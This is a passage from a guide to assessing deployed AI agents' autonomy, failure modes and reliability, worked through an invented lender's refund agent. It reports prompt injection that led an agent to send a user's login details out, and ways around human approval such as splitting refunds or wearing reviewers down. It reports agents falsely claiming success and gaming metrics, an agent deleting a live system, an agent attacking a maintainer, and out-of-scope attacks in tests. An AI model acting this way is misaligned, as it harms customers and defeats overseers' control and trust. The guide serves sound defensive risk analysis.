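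The inventory should therefore list every action that the access rights allow, including unwanted ones. Suppose the lender's engineers find that the credential for reading customer records also allows the agent to edit them, including the credit limit. The lender intends the agent only to recommend limits, but the inventory now needs a fifth row, "change a credit limit", with "nobody" in the consent column. The lender can delete that row once it replaces the credential with a read-only one. The payment key is harder to restrict because the agent needs it for small refunds. One solution is to have the payment system reject any larger payment that a clerk has not released.

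An agent may also have wider access than the person instructing it. A junior employee who is not allowed to see her colleagues' loans could ask an agent with access to look them up for her. Nannini and colleagues want developers to prevent this by limiting the agent to the access rights of whoever makes the request.

No inventory can be complete if the agent can find and connect to new tools while it runs. According to Nannini and colleagues, neither the draft EU standards nor any published guidance deals with this problem yet. The lender can avoid it by limiting the agent to a fixed list of tools.

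### What the agent can do, may do and does

The inventory describes what the agent can do. The lender also has to record the agent's permitted autonomy, which is what the lender allows it to do unasked, and its exercised autonomy, which is what it does unasked in daily use.

Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, propose a way to decide the permitted part. They rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5 and separately assign it one of five allowed autonomy levels:

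- **A1, "hands on":** The agent performs a small, bounded task when a person calls it.
- **A2, "instructions on":** The agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3, "eyes on":** The agent acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, a way to reverse it, or some other means of limiting the damage.
- **A4, "mind on":** People set goals and limits beforehand but do not supervise the steps, some of which may be irreversible.
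- **A5, "mind off":** People set policies, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within them.

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which determines the highest level they may consider. They start at that level and move down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation should redesign the application before deploying it.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to two of the company's systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its component agents rate only C3, but together they can plan and complete a multi-step repair, so the system rates C4. The company allows it A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable enough for A3 but may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo the choice of a wrongly sized part once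 the part is down a well. Zheng and colleagues explain these decisions but report no failure rates, so the examples illustrate the method without showing that it reduces risk.

Under the lender's plan, credit limits would be at A2 and large refunds at A3. Small refunds would be at A4, unless the lender found a way to reverse them or limit the damage. (Large refunds are at level 4 on the scale of user roles, so the two sets of numbers are not interchangeable.)

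Capability is a questionable upper limit on damage, though. A weak agent with an unrestricted payment key can do as much damage as a strong one, and will probably make more mistakes. To judge the worst case, the lender should look at access rights.

The scheme also has no category for exercised autonomy, which can differ from what the organisation intended. Suppose the refund software lets clerks switch on automatic approval, and they use it for 40 of the 100 large refunds in a month. The lender's policy would still require a clerk's consent for every large refund, but a person would see only 60 of the 2,000 refunds before payment, or 3% instead of the planned 5%.

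### How people use agents in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) provides some evidence on how much autonomy AI agents exercise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analyzed sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. The Claude Code data cover whole sessions. The tool calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could examine each call only in isolation. Privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

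By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve every action, but users can let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used this full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

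Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption does not necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

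The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably do not explain all of it. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. That may be true of their ability to finish coding tasks, but it does not establish whether an organisation could tolerate their mistakes.

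In the sample of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. This average is of little use to the lender, whose agent would make 2,000 payments a month.

All these figures come from one company, and many come from software development, where people can test a result before relying on it. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but they were also using Claude Code. The February data show that people can give the same product more freedom as they get used to it, although some may have been changing a default they disliked. The lender can't use these data to predict how its clerks will treat refunds, so it would have to log that itself, including how many approvals are automatic and how often staff step in.

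### Measuring and certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" for buyers who want to know how much help an agent needs before its release, when logs are not yet available. The tester sets a pass mark and has the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the mark, it is at level 5. If it fails, it repeats the tasks with a user who can approve or reject actions, as at level 4. If it fails again, it repeats them with a user who also gives feedback, as at level 3, and so on. The agent's level is the one at which it passes with the least involvement from the user. To save money, the tester can start at the level where the agent seems likely to pass.

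Suppose the lender's pass mark is 95%, and its agent gets 90% of test refunds right alone and 96% with a clerk's approvals. The agent would be at level 4. But this result mixes capability with design, which Feng and colleagues otherwise keep separate. One agent may fail alone because it lacks the ability, and another because its developers made it wait for approval, yet both could receive the same level. The pass mark also counts all errors equally, even if some of the wrong refunds went to strangers. The lender can use the test to set a minimum for human involvement, but the right amount may be higher.

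Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passed. Adding a tool or changing the environment could invalidate the certificate, in which case the developer would have to renew it, perhaps through a faster procedure if the change was minor.

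Feng and colleagues report no trial of either proposal. Certificates would give the lender an independent check on its supplier's claims, but Anthropic's data suggest that certifying an agent would be harder if users can switch on automatic approval. The agent's autonomy would then depend partly on its users, and the certifier would have to test the most permissive setting.

### Signs of a bad description

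An auditor can often recognise a poor description without testing the agent. These are some warning signs:

- The entries are purposes, such as "handles refunds", and not operations, such as "pays any amount to any account".
- Every action on the list is one that the organisation wants. An agent with broad credentials can usually do other things as well.
- The description calls an action reversible, but nobody has ever tried to reverse it.
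- The evidence of what the agent did comes only from the agent. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. The lender should check refunds against the payment system's own records.
- Permitted and exercised autonomy are identical after months of use, and nobody can produce the logs to support this.
- The description has no date, model version or list of tools, so a reader cannot tell whether it matches the agent that is now running.

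## Finding the ways it can fail

Once the lender has an accurate inventory of actions, it can work out the ways each one could fail, which engineers call failure modes. For each failure mode, the lender should record the mechanism, so that engineers can fix it, and a visible sign, so that staff can notice it.

### Failures of the agent

An agent **misreads its goal** when it follows the wording of a task but misses the point. If the lender tells its agent to refund duplicate charges, the agent might refund a customer who deliberately paid two equal instalments in one month. A clerk could misread the instruction too, but would probably ask, which agents don't reliably do. For example, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which sorts the failures of its own agents, includes runs in which an agent went ahead although the task was ambiguous. The typical sign of this failure is that every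 step looks correct but the customer disputes the result.

An agent **acts beyond its authorised scope** when, to finish a task, it takes a step that its access allows but its owner never meant to permit. Staff can check for this by looking in the log for tools or records that the agent used but the task did not need.

**False reports of success** arise because a language model can produce the message that usually follows a finished task even when the task isn't finished. If the payment system returns an unclear error, the agent may still tell the customer that her money is on its way. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several industry lists of failures, one of which lists "hallucinated completion" and "partial completion" separately. Partial completion is probably harder to spot, since some of the work has been done. In both cases, the agent's message will not match the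 payment system's records.

An agent **games its measure of success** when it improves the figure its owner watches without achieving what the figure is meant to measure. Suppose the lender tells the agent to settle as many complaints as possible in one conversation each. The agent could pay a small refund to everyone who complains, and no clerk would see the payments beforehand. The figure for settled complaints would improve, but refunds per complaint would rise even though the lender was making no more charging errors.

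**Prompt injection** works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a case in which an attacker hid instructions in a webpage, and an agent browsing the page for a user sent that user's login details to an outside server. The lender's agent reads whatever customers send it. A warning sign is an action unrelated to the customer's request, soon after the agent has read something from outside. This sign can be missing, though. In Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, reports that misleading material early in a long session could influence much later steps. No single step looked suspicious, so a reviewer would have had to examine the whole session.

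**Errors carry from step to step** when an agent relies on its earlier work without checking it. If it opens the wrong customer's file, it can do everything afterwards correctly and still pay the wrong person. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability estimate even though the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. A person who approves each step has a chance to catch such errors. Without that approval, the lender should be suspicious of any confident result that staff cannot trace to an original record.

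**Cooperating agents** can also fail as a group. In another case from the same experiments, agents that criticised each other's estimates abandoned a correct minority view. Cemri and colleagues catalogued such problems in 2025 in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises its three categories: flaws in the system's design, such as a missing stopping condition; poor coordination, such as agents ignoring each other's input; and inadequate checking of results. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST is based on agents that share a workspace, and that agents with different owners and private information can fail in further ways. The lender will face this situation when a customer sends her own AI agent to request a refund. If the two agents' records of the case disagree, something has gone wrong in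 their interaction.

**Drift** is a gradual change in behaviour that nobody decided on. It can occur when the supplier updates the model or when the agent saves notes that influence its later work. The agent can also change its own surroundings. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a deployed system's predictions can shift the data that follow. Customers who learn which complaint earns a refund, for example, will presumably make that complaint more often. Drift is also a legal problem, as Nannini and colleagues find it unclear when a change goes beyond the adaptation a provider anticipated and becomes a substantial modification under the AI Act. To detect drift, the lender can run the same test cases every month and compare the results.

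### Failures of the people around it

People **lose skills** they no longer use. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), which Microsoft's red team published in April 2025, lists the loss of organisational knowledge among the failures unique to agents. A clerk who has not calculated a refund for a year may be unable to check one, or to take over when somebody switches the agent off. The lender can test for this by switching the agent off for a morning.

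**Misplaced trust** in an agent can do damage even if the agent cannot act. Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in one week in March 2026. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference. On Amazon's account, the agent only gave advice, so a low autonomy level would not have prevented the failure.

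People may also trust a system too much without realizing it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites a controlled study in which software developers with AI assistance wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. A manager can ask staff what they checked before they accepted the agent's last few outputs, since vague answers suggest too much trust.

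An **unread log** is a particular danger at level 5, which includes the lender's small refunds. If customers are always the first to report a wrong refund, the service team is probably not reading the log. The software's access records will show whether anyone has opened it.

### Two incidents with disputed causes

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports these claims and Amazon's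 replies.

Amazon blames user error, saying that somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of access rights) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. The incident was much smaller than the regional AWS outage that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe. Amazon does not say in its post whether Kiro deleted the environment or how long the interruption lasted.

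The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon denies that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson said it happened elsewhere in the company, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

The two sides disagree more about what to call the cause than about what happened. Amazon described the December incident as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". But the excessive permissions increased the agent's agency, and the lack of a second approval increased its autonomy. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which adds an approval point. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, though an engineer might well have hesitated. An assessor does not need to settle the dispute, because on either account a good action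 inventory would have listed "delete a live system" and recorded that nobody's consent was needed.

In the other incident, an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the open-source software OpenClaw, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it in February 2026 because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set this easy task aside for beginners, as he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him, as the software developer Willison (2026) described at the time.

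Gardhouse and Oueslati write that the agent acted independently, which the evidence makes likely but does not prove. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this pattern good evidence that no person was operating the agent. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it in advance. The owner claimed to have supervised the agent only with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

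Nobody can verify this account, because the owner is anonymous and the only activity logs are public ones from GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. These are personal estimates by the target of the attack, but he also sets out the evidence against the explanation he considers most likely.

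If the owner's account is true, several failures combined. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, so an attack on a volunteer was far outside its scope. Its instruction file included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the owner does not know when the line appeared, so drift may have contributed. The owner had told the agent to blog about its work so that the owner could read about it there and receive fewer messages. The blog served as the agent's log, but the owner did not check the post before publication and kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

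### Searching one component at a time

The lender needs a systematic way to find failures before they happen. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works through a system component by component. For each component, the analysts ask how it could fail, what effect the failure would have and how anyone would notice. They usually rank the results afterwards. For the invented lender's refund action, part of the analysis might look like this:

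| Component | How it could fail | Effect | How staff would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer search | It returns another customer with the same name | A stranger receives the money | The right customer complains again |
| Language model | It treats two instalments as a duplicate charge | The customer receives money she was not due | The refund does not match the loan system |
| Bank details | A fraudster has replaced the account number | The fraudster receives the money | The customer asks where her refund is |
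| Payment tool | It pays but sends no confirmation, so the agent tries again | The customer receives the refund twice | The payment log contains two identical entries |
| Refund limit | A misplaced decimal point makes a large refund look small | No clerk reviews the payment | A large payment has no clerk's name beside it |
| Log | It stops recording | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | The log has a gap |

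FMEA is good at finding faults that have a definite location and often a simple remedy. To prevent duplicate refunds, for example, the lender could give each refund a unique reference and have the payment system reject any reference it has already used. Repeated attempts are a known problem. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 documented agent incidents that includes unlimited retries.

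But FMEA can miss harm that occurs when no component has failed. Suppose the lender owes a customer three times the limit for small refunds, and the agent, which is supposed to settle complaints quickly, pays her in three instalments. The agent has found the right customer and calculated the right total, the payment system has accepted three permitted payments, and the log has recorded them. Yet the agent has paid a large refund without a clerk's consent. The language model is also hard to analyse because nobody can list all the ways it might fail.

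### Searching for unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with how a system is controlled instead of with its individual components. Its premise is that accidents can result from interactions between controllers even when every part works as designed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* makes the same point about AI systems. A controller is anything that directs something else. In the lender's case, the agent controls the payment system, while the clerks and the service team control the agent.

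The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. In this case, the losses might be money reaching the wrong person and a customer not receiving money the lender owes her. They then diagram who controls what and what information each controller gets back. For every control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to take it, not take it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for circumstances that could lead to each unsafe action.

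| When the action is unsafe | The agent pays a refund | A clerk approves a large refund |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The agent divides a large refund into small ones | The bank details have changed since the clerk read the request |
| Withheld | The customer cannot cover her next bill | The request waits in a queue that nobody is watching |
| Mistimed | The customer's bank is already reversing the charge, so she receives the money twice | A colleague has already paid the customer by hand |
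| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent refunds one of two wrong charges and closes the case | The clerks turn on automatic approval during a busy week and leave it on |

The divided refund appears in the first row because the analysts asked when a payment would be unsafe rather than which part might break. The cause is that the payment system checks each payment separately and never adds them up. The lender could fix this by limiting each customer's weekly total. The question about withheld actions is also useful, because a refund that the agent wrongly refuses costs the lender nothing, so the lender might not otherwise notice it.

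STPA depends on the diagram, so if the analysts leave out the customer's bank, they may never ask what happens when the bank reverses a charge. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely a failure is, and analysts using it can easily overlook a small technical fault like the misplaced decimal point. The lender would benefit from applying STPA to the whole refund process and then FMEA to the parts that handle money. Neither method accounts for attackers unless the analysts deliberately include them.

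### Learning from other people's lists

Both methods also depend on the analysts' imagination, so it helps to compare the results with published lists of agent failures. How much a list can add depends on how it was compiled.

Bryan and colleagues used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for Microsoft's 2025 list of ways AI agents can fail. They examined current systems and ones they expected in the future, and interviewed outside developers. The list contains 27 failure modes, ten of them unique to agents. It excludes failures that agents inherit from their language models, and Microsoft's red team says it is not exhaustive.

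Microsoft's 2026 update partly tests that work. After attacking deployed agents for a year, the red team reported that its findings had confirmed some of the predictions and refuted others. The team most consistently exploited ways around human approval, such as wearing reviewers down with requests, and the 2025 list already included this failure. But the team also added seven categories, such as agents claiming permissions they do not have when dealing with other agents. FMEA therefore seems to have found the main weakness but missed several others. Microsoft describes frequencies only in words, so an assessor cannot calculate failure rates from the update. Red teams also look for failures that an attacker can cause, so they may miss ordinary mistakes.

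The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the ten main security risks for agentic applications. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP based the list on real incidents, not theory. That is good evidence that the failures occur, although the list cannot include incidents that nobody noticed or reported. Microsoft acknowledges that two members of the red team served on OWASP's expert review board, so the OWASP and Microsoft lists are not fully independent. If a failure appears on both, the lender should not count that as two separate confirmations.

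According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, Cemri and colleagues built MAST by analysing more than 200 records of what agents did in seven multi-agent frameworks and deriving its categories from the failures they saw. About 42% of failures came from the specification of the task or roles, 37% from coordination between agents and 21% from checking the results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives the total as 1,642 records, presumably from a later version, and mentions that a language model labelled them. MAST is the best of these sources on mistakes that happen without an attacker, but much of it concerns teams of agents, and the lender has only one agent.

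The lender could use MAST's categories on specification and checking to look for ordinary mistakes, and the Microsoft and OWASP lists to look for attacks. It would still have to work out how the agent might game its measure of success, because neither MAST nor Microsoft's 2025 list has an entry for that.

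## Estimating how likely and how serious each failure is

The lender will probably list more failure modes than it can deal with at once, so it has to decide which matter most. Its estimates of likelihood and severity will be rough, and a wide range it can justify is more useful than an unsupported precise figure.

### How small errors add up

A low error rate per step can still add up to a high chance of failure over a long task. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps completes 50 steps without an error 60.5% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99.9% does so 95.1% of the time. To complete 99% of its 50-step tasks without an error, an agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

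Errors are independent if an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Agents' errors are often not independent, because one early mistake can spoil many later steps, and an unusual request may cause trouble at several steps while routine requests cause none. This concentrates the errors in fewer tasks, so more tasks succeed than the formula predicts. With a 1% error rate at each of 50 steps, up to 99% of tasks could be free of errors if all the errors fell in the same few tasks. If no task contained more than one error, the figure would be 50%, the lowest possible. A cautious assessor can always use this lower figure, which is 100% minus the sum of the steps' error rates, because it doesn't assume independence.

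The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If an agent corrects nine out of ten errors, its rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of success over 50 steps rises from 60.5% to 95.1%. Correction works best when something outside the agent reveals the error, such as when the payment system rejects an account number. It does not help once the money has gone. Asking the agent to check its own work may not help much, because it can repeat the assumption that caused the error.

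### Time horizons and the constant failure rate

Suppliers rarely publish error rates per step. The best-known measure of how well agents perform on longer tasks is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to task length.

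METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated web page, explains that a two-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The lender therefore can't take its refund error rate directly from METR's chart, but it can learn how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer.

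Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*), so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

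The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. The model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He left open whether the model would hold for other kinds of work.

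Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, is a useful test of Ord's model. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 289 minutes. From that figure, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Anyone relying on the prediction for an 80% success rate would have given the agent tasks more than three times too long.

One AI model's results are noisy, but Ord abandoned the constant failure rate two months later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had run an analysis that allowed the failure rate to change during a task, and found that it fell for every AI model. If the rate does fall, agents do better than Ord's constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. This matches the direction of the error for Opus 4.5 but not its size. Ord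 had expected Hamilton's method to show an unusually steep fall for Opus 4.5, and was puzzled when the fall was similar to that of the other AI models.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such a curve cannot establish that the failure rate falls during a task. If some tasks are easy and others hard, each with its own constant failure rate, the few longest tasks that the agent completes are nearly all easy ones. Its failure rate then seems to fall with task length, although it never changes within any task. Zhao proves that a curve of METR's type, however precisely measured, is compatible with a failure rate that rises during a task.

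Running the same task repeatedly can help distinguish between these explanations. Zhao finds no evidence of a falling rate in METR's data, and some evidence against one for five leading models on the original tasks. These results depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, including that an hour-long task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

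If failures depend on how long the agent has been working, the lender could reduce them by shortening sessions. If they depend on the type of case, the lender should test duplicate charges, disputed fees and joint accounts separately, because the agent could have a good average and still get one type wrong nearly every time.

### What to do if you need 99%

An agent that handles payments has to succeed far more than half the time, and a 50% horizon is a poor predictor of how long a task it can complete that reliably. For Opus 4.5, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a curve of METR's type, drawn through the two measured horizons, gives about seven seconds. According to Ord, Hamilton's type of curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's type predicts, and there is not enough data to tell which is right. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

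METR says it does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the ones it measures, but a buyer also needs to know how long those horizons are now.

The chart's longest time horizons have also become uncertain. METR adopted a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and reports that the new estimates mostly fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the chart as having ended with that model. They also find that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI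 systems, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Anyone who needs 99% reliability therefore has to measure it on their own task. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the lender would need to run 299 independent test cases without an error.

### What a test without failures proves

The figure of 299 comes from a general rule. If an agent passes all of *n* independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the tests can't show that.

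Whether the tests are independent can make a large difference. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs. The tests targeted Claude Code in auto mode, a setting in which an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see beforehand, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested.

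If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound for each model is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same trick, so they may not be independent. If they always turn out the same way, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the bound rises to about 4%. For cases in between, a standard approximation for the effective number of independent attempts is 720 / (1 + 9*r*), where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, and the bound is about 2.3%.

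METR's data suggest that the correlation can be high, at least on ordinary tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the task's length. METR gives a similar example for GPT-5, an OpenAI model. On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Without the results for each scenario, it would be safer to use the bound of 4%.

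Even that bound applies only to attacks like the ones tested. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and real attackers can adapt theirs to the model they face. If one scenario in a hundred succeeds reliably, an attacker who finds it can also keep reusing it and succeed in far more than one attempt in a hundred.

The zeros are more informative because attacks in the same test succeeded 42 out of 720 times (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But even with no automated check, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The result is therefore good evidence about these models but weak evidence about how much auto mode adds. Anthropic paid for the test and used it to promote the product, though it did publish the main conditions.

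### Actions nobody asked for

Failure rates also depend on what the testers allow. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported one set of results in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 15%, even if the runs were independent.

The Institute also compared two OpenAI models in a full simulation, with no real system at risk. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards were off for the test of Astra, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public version would do this.

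The difference between the two models matters more to the lender than the percentages, which don't apply directly because its agent does not carry out cybersecurity tasks. A customer-service agent that stayed within its scope under one model may not do so under the next, even if the newer model is better at the work. The lender can test for this by including cases where the easiest way to finish a task is to use a record or tool the task does not call for.

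### Grading severity

A failure is more serious when the loss is larger or when staff can't reverse the error. Speed also matters because damage accumulates until somebody stops the agent. The lender's agent pays about 63 small refunds a day, so a fault in all of them would affect more than 400 customers in a week. The assessor should also count the people affected and consider which of their rights are at stake, because discrimination harms people in ways beyond losing money.

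For the invented lender, the grades might look like this:

| Failure | Size | Can anyone reverse it? | Speed | People affected | Rights at stake | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small refund goes to the wrong person | A small sum | Only if the recipient returns it | Ends with one payment | One customer | Usually none | Low |
| The agent pays every small refund twice | About 63 extra payments a day | Only if customers return the money | Grows until someone notices | Over 400 in a week | Usually none | Medium |
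| The agent reveals one customer's finances to another | Hard to price | No | Immediate | One customer, perhaps her household | Privacy | High |
| The agent recommends lower limits for an ethnic minority | Hard to price | Partly; the lender can restore the limits | Slow and hard to see | Every customer in the group | Freedom from discrimination | High |

The last two failures get a high grade because of a single column. Averaging the columns would have made the privacy breach look minor, because it affects few people and costs the lender little at first.

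Anthropic graded harmful actions by Claude Code from 0 to 10, based on how far the damage reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Concrete examples like these help different assessors give similar grades. The scale suits software, though, so the lender would have to write its own examples for harms such as a biased credit limit.

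### Scores that combine everything

Several researchers have tried to reduce all of this to one score for each agent or action. In *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), a language model picks out the dimensions of risk relevant to each action, such as privacy or reversibility, and scores each from 0 to 1. People can correct the results. AURA then takes a weighted average of the scores and rescales it to run from 0 to 100. In the sample thresholds, an action below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 needs some safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a person. In the paper's example, an agent about to submit someone's personal data to a website scores 58, so it first has to confirm the e-mail address and verify the user.

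An average can hide a single serious problem. If an action scores 1 on reversibility and 0 on nine other dimensions of equal weight, its total is 10, well inside the range for automatic approval under the sample thresholds. To catch such cases, Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions. This action would score 60 on their concentration measure, which runs from 0 to 100, and they recommend reviewing such outliers.

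ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, avoids the problem by classifying an agent by its worst score. Assessors rate the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does autonomy level 5. Its small refunds alone would make the lender's agent high-risk.

This is cautious, but it depends on the assessor choosing the right number, which is easy to get wrong, as Liu and colleagues' own example of a payment agent shows. Their rubric reserves a 3 on "action authority" for agents with full authority to execute transactions. They say the example agent executes purchases and payments, yet give it a 1, the score for agents that only read or advise. They also give it a 1 for reversibility. A 3 on action authority would move it from medium to high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge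 that scoring is subjective. ARC also separates agents poorly, since it rates four of its seven example types as high-risk and none as low-risk.

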